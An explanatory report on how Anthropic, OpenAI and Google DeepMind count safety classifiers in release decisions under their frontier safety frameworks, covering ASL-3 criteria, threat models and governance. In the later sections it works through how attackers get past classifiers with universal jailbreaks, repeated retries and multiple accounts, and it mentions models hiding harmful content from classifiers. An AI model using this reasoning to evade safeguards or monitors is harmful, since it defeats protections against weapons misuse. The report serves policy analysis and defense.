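# How frontier safety frameworks credit classifier safeguards in deployment decisions

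## Safety frameworks, capability thresholds and safety classifiers

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer specifies in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous and what protections it will put in place before releasing such a model. "Frontier" means the most capable models of the day. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was early to adopt such a framework. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in September 2023, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed with its Preparedness Framework that December.

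Much of these policies concerns misuse, in which a person seeks a model's help with a biological or chemical weapon or with breaking into computer systems. Developers have come to rely on safety classifiers to prevent it. A safety classifier is a trained model or detector, separate from the assistant, that judges whether an exchange is harmful. A classifier that can block the exchange before the user gets the answer is a real-time guard. How much developers rely on a classifier depends on its place in the series of decisions that runs from testing a model to releasing it.

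### From capability test to release

Anthropic went through this whole process publicly with Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company promises not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety and security measures keep the risk acceptably low. The policy defines capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger protections. The relevant threshold for Opus 4 was CBRN-3 (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). A model reaches it when it can significantly help people with a basic background in science or engineering to obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons.

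According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude Opus 4 clearly outperformed the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 on tasks used as proxies for weapons work. Some outside red-teamers (testers who act as attackers) also reported that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested before. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out the need for stronger protection, so it applied that protection as a precaution. It did not claim that Opus 4 had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold, and the evidence did not establish this. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model of the same generation, did not come near the threshold.

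CBRN-3 is paired with a protection level called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which consists of a security standard and a deployment standard. The security standard guards against theft of the model's weights, the trained numbers that make up the model. The deployment standard covers misuse by people with ordinary access to the model. It requires safeguards that are "robust to persistent attempts at misuse", a phrase that Anthropic then had to interpret for itself.

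Anthropic next wrote a safeguards report, the document in which a developer argues that its safeguards meet the required level. The redacted public version is the *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). It relies heavily on real-time guards that scan both user inputs and the model's outputs. At launch these guards covered only biological weapons, although the threshold applies to four classes of weapon. Anthropic concluded that its safeguards met the standard and released Opus 4, adding that it might remove the extra protections if further testing put the model below the threshold.

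OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of that policy, follows much the same steps under different names. It sets two levels for each danger it tracks. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model is Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat. In biology and chemistry, a model counts as High if it gives novices with a basic technical background enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what they could have done using the tools available in 2021.

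OpenAI begins testing with automated evaluations. For each one, it sets in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached the threshold. If the results are unclear, the company can order "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or sessions with outside experts. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, to find out what a determined attacker could extract. It still treats any single result as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to draw out a model's abilities.

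The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which judges whether the model has crossed the threshold. If it has, a Safeguards Report must describe each way the harm could occur, the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work, and the risk that remains with them in place. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and may reject the group's advice, and a board committee oversees the process.

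The two thresholds are worded similarly, but a borderline model could meet one and not the other. Anthropic's covers significant help with obtaining, producing or deploying a weapon, while OpenAI's covers help that enables a novice to create one. In its safeguards report, Anthropic counts only the harm that AI adds to what attackers could do with the tools of 2023, whereas OpenAI's baseline is 2021. Neither threshold is a precise cutoff. OpenAI describes its determination as a holistic judgment on all the available evidence, and Anthropic acted because it could not resolve its doubt about whether its model had crossed the threshold.

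In the two chains as they stood in 2025, the developer ran or commissioned the tests, wrote the argument for its own safeguards and then judged that argument itself. Outsiders contributed evidence and advice but did not make the final decision.

### Why the credit matters

Before 2025, developers mostly argued that a model was safe to release because it was not capable enough to cause severe harm. In April 2025, OpenAI said its evaluations had so far shown that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. While that held, a filter that missed harmful content could allow lesser harms, but the case against catastrophic risk did not depend on it.

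Once the evaluations stop supporting that argument, the developer can withhold the model, make it less capable, or argue that its safeguards keep the risk low enough. The frameworks allow the third option. OpenAI states in the change log for its 2025 version that reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability. Crediting a safeguard here means subtracting the risk it is believed to remove before judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A developer can then use safeguards to release a model it considers too dangerous to release without them.

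OpenAI's own framework would have barred the release of GPT-6 Astra if the company had not counted the model's safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that the model meets the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with no person guiding each step. It then states that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for the model to be released. The release began two days later, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

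The chain can also end with no release. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it was holding back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, while it worked to meet its safety standards.

Giving safeguards too little credit has very different consequences from giving them too much. The first error leaves people without a useful model for a while, whereas the second gives the public access to a model with roughly the capabilities found in testing, behind a filter that does not work as claimed.

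### Three kinds of protection

Developers usually present their safeguards as layers, and the layers differ in what an attacker has to do to get past them.

The first kind is refusal trained into the assistant itself. It was a mainstay of ASL-2, the baseline level under which Anthropic had deployed all its models before Opus 4. Trained refusal is vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a system to give help its safeguards should prevent. Anthropic acknowledged in its safeguards report that widely known jailbreaks could get around the refusals of most AI models at the time. Training has improved since. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, which still leaves 8.5% for other safeguards to stop.

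The second kind is a separate classifier, which may read the request, the reply or both. An attacker now has to get a harmful answer out of the assistant and also past the classifier. Some classifiers work as offline monitors, which review exchanges afterward with more computing power and time than a real-time classifier can use. An offline monitor cannot take back an answer, but it can reveal a jailbreak in use so that the developer can fix the real-time classifier. All of these are still learned systems that generalize from examples, and nobody can prove that they will judge the next exchange correctly.

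The third kind of safeguard is a limit that does not depend on learned judgment. The developer may withhold a model altogether or open it only to people it has checked. It may also cap how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, as Anthropic began to do under ASL-3, so that stealing the weights would take a long time. A person without an account cannot get in by wording a prompt cleverly, but these limits can still fail through a stolen password or careless vetting.

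In practice, these kinds of safeguard overlap. Anthropic's access controls for Opus 4 mostly relaxed protection by letting organizations that passed a check obtain exemptions from the classifiers. With Astra, OpenAI first offered the most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers and planned to widen access through a program called Daybreak Blue, while the general public received a more restricted configuration. General users still interact with Astra, however, and as far as OpenAI has described the arrangement, it relies largely on trained refusals and classifiers to keep them from using the advanced abilities. The limit on access therefore depends partly on how well those refusals and classifiers work.

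### The basic terms, on a harmless example

Suppose a school gives its pupils a homework assistant and wants to keep it from revealing the answers to next week's exam. The school adds a classifier, a second model that reads every exchange and marks it as a leak or harmless. Testers produce 100 exchanges that leak answers, and the classifier catches 95 of them. Its recall, the share of harmful exchanges it catches, is 95%.

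If the classifier blocks a pupil who asks for help with last year's paper, that is a false positive. A classifier that blocks 20 out of 10,000 harmless exchanges has a false positive rate of 0.2%. Even at that low rate, most blocks would be mistakes, because real leaks are so rare. In a million exchanges of which 100 are leaks, this classifier would stop 95 leaks and about 2,000 harmless questions, so about 21 of every 22 blocks would be mistakes. The school could raise recall by blocking on weaker suspicion, but more pupils would then lose legitimate help. Developers face the same trade-off. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI had warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

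If a pupil asks the assistant to write a play scene in which a teacher reads the exam answers aloud, and it complies, the pupil has used a jailbreak. If the same scene works for most of the questions on the exam, it is a universal jailbreak. Even a high average recall over a test set is weak evidence that a classifier will stop someone who has found a universal jailbreak, because a trick that fooled the classifier once will probably fool it again. If misses were independent, someone who needed ten answers and had one try at each would have about a one in ten trillion chance (0.05^10) of getting all ten past a classifier with 95% recall. With a universal jailbreak the misses are not independent, so the chance can be far higher.

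To learn what its safeguards block, the school needs a helpful-only model, a version of the assistant without refusals or a classifier. It asks both versions the same exam questions and compares the answers. If a jailbroken answer from the safeguarded version is vague where the helpful-only answer is exact, the safeguards have still kept some detail from the user.

Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with the model than without it. If two similar groups of pupils take a practice test, and the group with the model averages 70 points while the other averages 55, the uplift is 15 points.

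Finally, the head teacher wants to know whether the assistant is fit for use. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The school might argue that the assistant is acceptable for homework because few pupils can get a leak past the classifier, staff notice most leaks within a day, and teachers can change a leaked question before the exam. Each step in this argument can be checked and could be wrong. The case doesn't cover letting pupils take the assistant into the exam hall, which would need a separate argument. A safeguards report is similar, but is meant to show that the safeguards meet a particular protection level.

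### Timeline

Both policies have changed since the Opus 4 release. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 around Risk Reports, which assess risk across all its deployed models, and the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is 3.4. Anthropic still relied on classifiers in its safety argument after the rewrite, listing real-time guards among the protections for its ASL-3 models in a Risk Report from early 2026. OpenAI was rewriting its framework by August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), but it still used the 2025 definition of Critical when it assessed Astra.

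- September 2023: Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy takes effect.
- December 2023: OpenAI publishes its first Preparedness Framework.
- May 2025: Anthropic activates ASL-3 protections with the release of Claude Opus 4.
- July 2025: OpenAI releases ChatGPT agent, the first system it treats as High in biology.
- February 2026: Anthropic replaces its policy with version 3.0.
- September 2026: OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, the first model it has designated Critical.

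## What the frameworks require a safeguard to show

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to show that their safeguards achieve a result, which they described in words. Neither company's policy sets a share of harmful exchanges that a classifier must catch. The wording of the result determines what kind of evidence counts in a classifier's favor and how much a classifier may miss.

### The ASL-3 Deployment Standard

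When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, version 2.2 of its policy required the company to meet seven criteria to show that its safeguards were robust to persistent attempts at misuse. Anthropic reprinted the criteria in its report on activating the protections. A classifier is much more relevant to some of them than to others.

1. Threat modeling. Anthropic must make a compelling case that it has mapped the ways in which someone could misuse the system catastrophically. A classifier cannot help here, because people have to decide what it should look for.
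2. Defense in depth. Anthropic must build a series of layers, each meant to catch attempts that got past the one before. A classifier can be one of these layers. The standard gives high overall recall as an example of what the layers might achieve.
3. Red-teaming. Tests must demonstrate that attackers with realistic access and resources are highly unlikely to be able to consistently extract information that greatly increases their ability to cause catastrophic harm, relative to other available tools. A classifier may be the reason the system passes, but only people attacking the whole system can show that it does.
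4. Rapid remediation. Anthropic must show that it will find and fix jailbreaks before they meaningfully increase an adversary's ability to cause a catastrophe. An offline monitor can help find them, and retraining the real-time guard on similar examples can help fix them.
5. Monitoring. Anthropic must specify in advance what evidence would show that the system is operating within the accepted range of risk, and must review its performance regularly. Offline monitors supply part of that evidence.
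6. Trusted users. If Anthropic gives vetted customers a version with weaker safeguards, it must show that other controls provide equivalent assurance. A classifier does not count toward this criterion, since it is often the safeguard that Anthropic has relaxed.
7. Third-party environments. Anthropic must document how its models meet the other criteria when they run on a partner's systems. A classifier helps if Anthropic applies it consistently there too.

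Anthropic's table matching measures to criteria lists real-time guards, which are classifiers, under only two headings, defense in depth and third-party environments, but they play a larger role. Anthropic calls them central to its deployment protections, its red-teamers spent much of their effort attacking them, and it plans to fix new jailbreaks by reinforcing them. If the classifiers turned out to be much weaker than Anthropic believed, its case would also be weaker on red-teaming and rapid remediation.

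The red-teaming criterion comes closest to a pass mark, but its qualifying words make it considerably less strict. "Consistently" means that one leaked answer is not a failure. "Greatly increases" excludes answers too vague or too familiar to be of much use. Because the criterion compares the system with other available tools, the threshold can change as those tools improve. It also covers only generally accessible systems, which excludes those for vetted customers. Anthropic interpreted the standard similarly, saying that its measures were not meant to stop people from extracting single, commonly available facts, because it expects most of the danger to come from help over many exchanges.

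A footnote to the same criterion leaves open the number of red-teaming hours, the level of access testers should have, and what result would count as passing. Anthropic explains that a principled pass mark depends on other things, such as how good its monitoring is and how quickly it can respond to jailbreaks. This is reasonable, since a jailbreak that takes experts weeks to find and works for two days is less dangerous than one that takes an afternoon to find and works for months. But it also lets Anthropic make up for a poor result on one criterion with a good result on another. Because the policy doesn't specify how much one result can offset another, an outsider would struggle to establish that the company had failed.

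Anthropic is firmer about released weights in the footnote. It writes that these tests may be difficult or impossible to pass if a developer publishes a model's weights, or lets untrusted users fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data) without oversight, because users could probably remove the safeguards easily. Someone with a copy of the weights wouldn't even need to remove a separate classifier, because it runs on the developer's computers and they would have no reason to run it themselves.

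The seven criteria do not mention classifiers. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in October 2024, it replaced a list of specific safeguards with required outcomes so that it could change its methods as it learned more. On its policy page, Anthropic published a separate, non-binding plan with four layers: access controls, real-time classifiers on prompts and replies, slower monitoring classifiers, and a procedure for detecting and patching jailbreaks. Anthropic could have met the standard in another way, but in February 2026 it cited its increasingly accurate input and output classifiers as an example of the stronger safeguards that the policy had led it to develop.

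### OpenAI's three claims

OpenAI's 2025 framework starts from the possible routes to a severe harm. For each route, OpenAI identifies safeguards, a way to measure how well each safeguard works, and an "efficacy threshold" that it should reach. Against malicious users, OpenAI can rely on three kinds of claim, and one of them is enough for a route if it addresses that route sufficiently.

A robustness claim is that users cannot get the dangerous capability out of the model, for instance because it refuses and resists jailbreaks. A usage monitoring claim is that, although the model may sometimes help malicious users, monitors will stop or catch them before their misuse reaches an unacceptable scale. A trust-based access claim is that people with access to the model will not use it to cause severe harm.

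OpenAI puts classifiers that block harmful answers under usage monitoring rather than robustness. The robustness safeguards it lists are mostly changes to the model itself, such as training it to refuse, erasing dangerous knowledge from it, or steering its internal activity as it runs. The monitoring row includes auxiliary models that detect harmful tasks and automatic blocking of unsafe requests and responses, alongside human investigators, account bans and contacts with law enforcement.

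How good a classifier has to be depends on whether it is judged under robustness or usage monitoring. Under robustness, a safeguard must keep malicious users from getting the capability. Under usage monitoring, a classifier can miss some harmful replies and still be adequate, provided that OpenAI catches the user within an acceptable time. That seems a fair test for a long hacking campaign, in which the criminal has to keep coming back to the model. It is harder to defend in biology if a user can collect what he needs before anyone notices, since closing his account does not take the information away.

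The suggested evidence also differs. For robustness, OpenAI lists how far red-teamers get with given resources, how often jailbreaks appear in real use, and results from bounties and benchmarks. For monitoring, it lists detection precision (the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful) and recall, how quickly human reviewers respond, how long a known jailbreak takes to patch, and whether red-teamers can create a certain number of accounts without detection. A classifier could have high precision and recall and still be reliably bypassed by a skilled attacker, which is one reason to want the robustness tests too.

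OpenAI does not treat the division as strict. It calls the lists illustrative, and it defines robustness broadly enough that the term could arguably include a real-time guard. By November 2026, OpenAI's overview of how it manages frontier risk listed blocking safeguards separately from monitoring.

### What "sufficiently minimize" requires

OpenAI may release a model that reaches the High level once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a phrase OpenAI does not define further. The Safety Advisory Group bases its judgment on the model's level of capability, the harms that could follow, the safeguards and their effectiveness, and the baseline risk from other companies' models. The group draws on the Safeguards Report, which should disclose any notable limitations in the information it provides.

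Until 2025, OpenAI measured safeguards partly by rerunning its capability evaluations on the protected model. It then dropped that approach, calling it flawed. A model that refuses direct questions gets a low score, but that score is poor evidence of what someone with a working jailbreak could obtain. OpenAI now assesses each safeguard and its efficacy more thoroughly, which should make it harder to credit a classifier for handling easy cases.

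Credit for a safeguard can carry over from one model to the next. OpenAI's framework applies to a new deployment only if the model could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks an existing Safeguards Report does not address. OpenAI expects that most deployments will need few new safeguards and little additional stress-testing. This avoids repeated work when two models are alike. But a later model may be better at the dangerous task, or better at hiding harmful content in an innocent-looking reply, than the one the classifier was tested with. OpenAI has promised to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected, but by then the new model may already be in use.

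The Safety Advisory Group cannot stop a release on its own. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members, makes the final decision, and can decide without the group's participation. A board committee can review leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them.

The 2025 framework sets no safeguard standard for Critical models and requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified one. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. It was still rewriting the framework in August 2026, and much of the existing document dated from 2023, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

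### When a rival has weaker safeguards

OpenAI may require less of its own safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections. It calls this an adjustment for marginal risk, meaning the risk that its own model adds to what already exists. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the other developer has released such a model without those protections. It must then judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support its claim that they are.

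Suppose a rival releases a model that can help novices make biological weapons and puts no classifier in front of it. People blocked by OpenAI's classifier can now use the rival's model instead, so the classifier prevents less harm. The argument depends on the two models being about equally useful to an attacker. If OpenAI's model is clearly better at the task, its classifier still blocks help that the rival's model can't provide. The condition about overall risk covers this case, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met. The promise to stay more protective than the rival adds little here, because almost any filter is more protective than none.

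Anthropic's earlier policies had a similar escape clause, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for the research organization GovAI. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second version let it do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic said it would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate the risk.

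The current policy mainly requires disclosure and approval in such cases. If Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and goes ahead partly because its contribution to that risk is small, its Risk Report must compare its safeguards with those of competitors and explain how the comparison affected the decision. If the small contribution is a major part of the justification, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the company's directors, must explicitly approve the report.

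### What version 3 of Anthropic's policy changed

Under version 2.2, Anthropic committed to a result and chose how to achieve it. Under version 3, which took effect in February 2026, Anthropic instead commits to keeping certain safeguards, including classifiers, and presents the result mainly as a recommendation for the whole industry.

For known types of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. These include guards at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, which were trained on synthetic examples of permitted and prohibited uses. Anthropic also recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" that its models will not make individual users or small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. This argument would probably require restrictions on the model's behavior or quick detection of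 misuse, and a strong case that attackers would struggle to get around these measures reliably and for long. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation but will not guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting.

The new commitment is easier to check in one respect, because an outsider can find out whether the classifiers are still there. But the policy does not specify how to measure "at least as robust", and a fixed standard may protect less over time. If a classifier performs only as well as the first one while the underlying model has become more capable, the help it lets through will be more dangerous. The old wording would have required Anthropic to ask whether its safeguards still resisted persistent misuse. Anthropic can now meet its firm commitment without answering that question, although its Risk Reports should address it.

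For new types of weapon, the gap between Anthropic's plan and its recommendation is wider. Anthropic recommends that even a well-funded and well-staffed group should be unlikely to jailbreak a model reliably. It plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and to give policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to such threats early. It does not commit to a more robust classifier against these stronger attackers.

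Anthropic justifies the change by pointing to a collective action problem. If one developer stops to improve its safeguards while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. Williams and Freund find this largely convincing, although they worry that dropping the implied promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They point out that the company did not lower any existing protections, and they would rather it be honest about its limits than make a commitment it would not keep.

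They also note that version 3 of Anthropic's policy removed radiological and nuclear risks from its categories, along with references to cyber operations. Cyber operations had never been a formal category, only a capability under active assessment. The policy therefore has no threshold specifically for cyber misuse and no stated level of protection that a cyber classifier would help meet.

Anthropic has also changed how it judges the remaining risk. Version 2.2 committed the company to keeping risks below acceptable levels. If it could not put the ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, it had to act promptly to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic now analyzes the risk left after its safeguards, discusses whether it meets its own recommendations for the industry, and explains whether the benefits justify the risk. Anthropic can therefore describe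 a risk as significant and still release the model. But the reports create one new obligation. If Anthropic describes a classifier as part of its protection, it must either keep its practice in line with that description or report the change.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a Risk Report is adequate. Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a report is significantly redacted and covers models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. Williams and Freund object that the arrangement still relies largely on self-reporting, because Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

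### Google DeepMind and the legal frameworks

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. When a model reaches a relevant one, the company conducts a safety case review before releasing the model to the public. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes these reviews as detailed analyses of how the company has reduced risks to "manageable levels", but does not define "manageable" numerically. Version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, added a lower set of thresholds to spot less extreme risks sooner.

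Regulators have begun to require such documents. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out in more detail what developers whose models could pose systemic risks should do under the EU's AI Act, and California has its own frontier AI law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 covers both and is the company's public summary of the safety and security framework it maintains under the European code.

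In this document, OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk. It also allows for "appropriate safety margins", such as treating a model as having crossed a threshold when the company cannot rule this out. That margin applies to the model's capability, and OpenAI gives no similar example of a margin for overestimating its safeguards. The document lists classifiers among the monitoring tools that help the company tell, after launch, whether it needs further measures.

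OpenAI must also write down why it considers the risk acceptable, including reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. This could be useful for classifiers, because readers could later check whether those conditions had occurred. For instance, a developer could write that its reasoning would fail if a universal jailbreak became public and stayed unpatched for a week.

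The legal document's threshold for severe harm looks much stricter than the Preparedness Framework's. It starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, whereas the Preparedness Framework's starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars. The effect on safeguards is less clear, because the upper two of the legal document's three tiers for biological, chemical and cyber capability repeat OpenAI's High and Critical definitions almost word for word, and neither document uses its harm threshold to set a minimum performance for a classifier.

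| Framework | What the developer must show | Numerical bar for safeguards | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 Deployment Standard (2025) | That its measures are robust to persistent attempts at misuse, under seven criteria | None; red-teaming hours and pass marks left open | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, policy version 3.4 (July 2026) | That it keeps classifier guards at least as robust as its first ones; a strong argument against catastrophic misuse is a recommendation | None | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and Trust if marginal risk plays a major role |
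| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | That safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm | No published figure; OpenAI sets a threshold for each safeguard | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | That residual risk is within acceptable levels, with safety margins | None | OpenAI, informed by its advisory group and, where appropriate, outside experts |
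| Google DeepMind, framework version 3.1 (April 2026) | That it has reduced risks to manageable levels | None in its announcement | Google DeepMind, through a safety case review |

### The dispute over vague standards

AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks AI developers' safety practices, has objected that OpenAI's High standard does not state a level of assurance. The framework's text supports this objection. OpenAI lists safeguards it might use and ways it might test them, but warns that these examples are not a definitive checklist. A company could therefore adopt every safeguard on the list without knowing whether it had met the standard, or adopt a few and declare them sufficient.

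Anthropic reads its own standard qualitatively because this risk cannot yet be quantified from real-world statistics. Mass-casualty attacks carried out with a chatbot's help have no record comparable to airlines' count of accidents per million flights. To turn a classifier's recall into a probability of catastrophe, a developer would need to know how many people will try such an attack, how many of them will find a jailbreak, and how many of those could then finish the work. Developers are also uncertain how dangerous a model is without safeguards, so they cannot say precisely how much of the danger a classifier has to remove. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but that slower laboratory trials gave ambiguous results and tended to finish only after more powerful models had appeared.

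This is a good reason not to state a probability of catastrophe, but a weaker one for giving no numbers at all. Developers can already measure how many hours experts need to find a universal jailbreak, what share of harmful exchanges a classifier catches on a fixed test, and how many days a patch takes. OpenAI lists measures of this kind as possible evidence. Anthropic also gave a rough figure that did not require knowing the probability of a theft. In the neighboring ASL-3 Security Standard, it expected that adequate protection against theft of the weights would require 5 to 10 percent of its employees to work on security or something close to it.

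Fixed numbers could still cause two problems. When Anthropic loosened its rules for testing capabilities in 2024, it explained that specific methods can become outdated as research moves on, and the same is probably true of jailbreak tests. A developer might also tune its classifier to a published test without making it any harder to fool in practice. Both problems seem manageable if the developer updates its numbers and treats meeting them as necessary but not sufficient for release. Without a number set in advance, nobody outside the company can tell whether it chose its standard before or after seeing the results.

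Anthropic concedes part of this in its current policy. Because the policy asks for strong arguments instead of fixed lists of safeguards, Anthropic acknowledges that companies may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. It suggests that the best solution would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must make such arguments and which arguments are adequate.

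## Which threats the classifiers are credited against

A promise to be robust to persistent misuse is hard to test without a threat model, which describes the attacker, the help they need, the harm and the steps leading to it. The threat model also determines which classifier failures matter. Anthropic used a threat model to turn its ASL-3 standard into a much narrower task, and most of the credit it gives its classifiers applies only to that task.

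### Anthropic's reading of its standard

Anthropic interpreted the standard as requiring it to identify the most salient and likely paths by which AI could help people obtain and use CBRN weapons, and to put "significant obstacles" in those paths. The company acknowledged that the standard could be read more strictly, as requiring it to guard against every path, including unlikely ones that are far harder to block, or as requiring safeguards that work every time.

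Anthropic rejected both stricter readings. It argued that its policy requires monitoring and rapid fixes, which would make little sense if defenses were expected never to fail, and that the burdens of the stricter readings would be out of proportion to their benefits. The first argument is a good answer to anyone who demands perfection, but it does little to establish how many paths the company must cover. For that, Anthropic relies on its own judgment of which paths are likely.

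When Anthropic made the commitment, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak, and the company saw ending that situation as the standard's main purpose. It claimed success because universal jailbreaks had become significantly harder to develop or obtain. That is a real improvement, but because they were so easy to find at the start, a skilled and patient attacker might still be able to get one.

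### The persistent-guidance assumption

Anthropic then asked how much help an attacker with a basic technical background would need. It consulted Deloitte, the biosecurity organization SecureBio and experts convened by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. According to Anthropic, these discussions indicated that the work demands knowledge and skill, often fails, and frequently includes one or more bottleneck steps. The company concluded that a non-expert would need persistent guidance, meaning dozens of queries over weeks or months.

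An attacker who needs dozens of usable answers needs a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many questions rather than a prompt that happens to work once. It must also leave the model's ability intact, because vague or wrong answers are of little use in a long and delicate project. Anthropic calls this a "highly effective universal jailbreak", and its safeguards are mainly meant to keep such attacks rare. Universality and effectiveness are both matters of degree, so a method that works on half the questions with a slight loss of accuracy would still help an attacker somewhat.

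### A hypothetical: forty answers

Suppose a person needs 40 answers from a model and can retry without limit, and a classifier blocks each attempt independently with probability 0.9. He would need ten attempts per answer on average, or 400 in total, of which the classifier would block 360. At 20 attempts a day he would finish in about three weeks, well within the time that Anthropic assumes he has, so the classifier alone would slow him down but not stop him.

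However, 360 blocked attempts are easy to notice if the developer monitors for them. If the developer closes an account after 20 blocks, the person will have about two answers by then and will need roughly 18 accounts to collect all 40. Most of the credit then belongs to detecting the account and preventing him from opening another. The classifier still matters, largely because its blocks alert the developer to the account.

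If he instead has one jailbreak that works every time, he needs only 40 attempts, and the classifier blocks none of them. The classifier may have blocked some of his attempts while he was developing the jailbreak, but if he copied it from someone else, there may be no warning.

An attacker's chance of success also depends heavily on how many answers he needs. If he needs only one, he has an 88% chance of getting it before the developer closes his account, even with the 20-block limit (1 − 0.9^20). This figure is illustrative, because real attempts are not independent. People learn from each block, and some questions are harder to get through than others.

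The two companies describe different ways of noticing such users. In February 2026, Anthropic said it had put less emphasis on offline monitoring because it had not found the monitoring actionable enough. Its real-time guards could still provide a count of blocks for each account, but the count would help only if someone acted on it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes using automated systems and human reviewers to find and ban people seeking help with biological threats, including those who return under other accounts. OpenAI therefore credits account enforcement more explicitly than Anthropic does.

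### What gets less assurance

Anthropic provisionally left short interactions out of its main analysis. It also claims less protection against approaches to CBRN weapons that it did not focus on, because it built its classifiers around particular uses. It understandably does not publish details of those approaches, for fear of encouraging misuse, so outsiders cannot judge how much falls outside the analysis.

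In its announcement of the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic excluded non-universal jailbreaks and single, commonly available facts from the threats the protections are meant to stop. Excluding the facts adds little risk, since a search engine also supplies them, but excluding non-universal jailbreaks is more questionable. An attacker whose project has one bottleneck step may need only a jailbreak that works for that step, if he can manage the rest with other sources.

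The classifiers can still offer some protection when there is less assurance. They are meant to block every use of concern, including brief ones, and Anthropic believes that most jailbreaks make the model's answers worse. It concedes that it is harder to be confident about the reduction in risk if short sessions turn out to be enough.

### Whether a short session could be enough

Anthropic described how its assumption might fail. A non-expert could use the model to write a detailed plan in a short time, then spend months carrying it out without further help. The company said in May 2025 that it could not confidently judge how likely this was, and it repeated the assumption and the doubt in February 2026. Its main reply is that someone with months to spend is far more likely to benefit from repeated advice than from a single interaction. That is plausible, but short access could still be enough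 for an attacker even if long access is more useful.

The assumption has some expert support. OpenAI worked with outside specialists to map the stages of a biological attack and also concluded that an attacker would have to keep using the model for weeks or months. But SecureBio advised both companies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

The most relevant experiment is a trial in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to Anthropic, those using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63% on average, against 25% for a control group with only the internet. All the participants' plans still had critical failures, which suggests that they would have needed more help or expertise to produce a workable plan. The trial tested planning rather than laboratory work. It also does not isolate the effect of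 a single session, because two days leaves time for dozens of queries.

How well the classifiers protect against novices depends heavily on the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill needed to turn written instructions into results. Anthropic reports that experts disagree about how important it is. If it matters a great deal, a novice with a good plan will get stuck and have to ask the model for more help, and the classifiers may block those later requests. If it matters less, he could get much further with one good plan.

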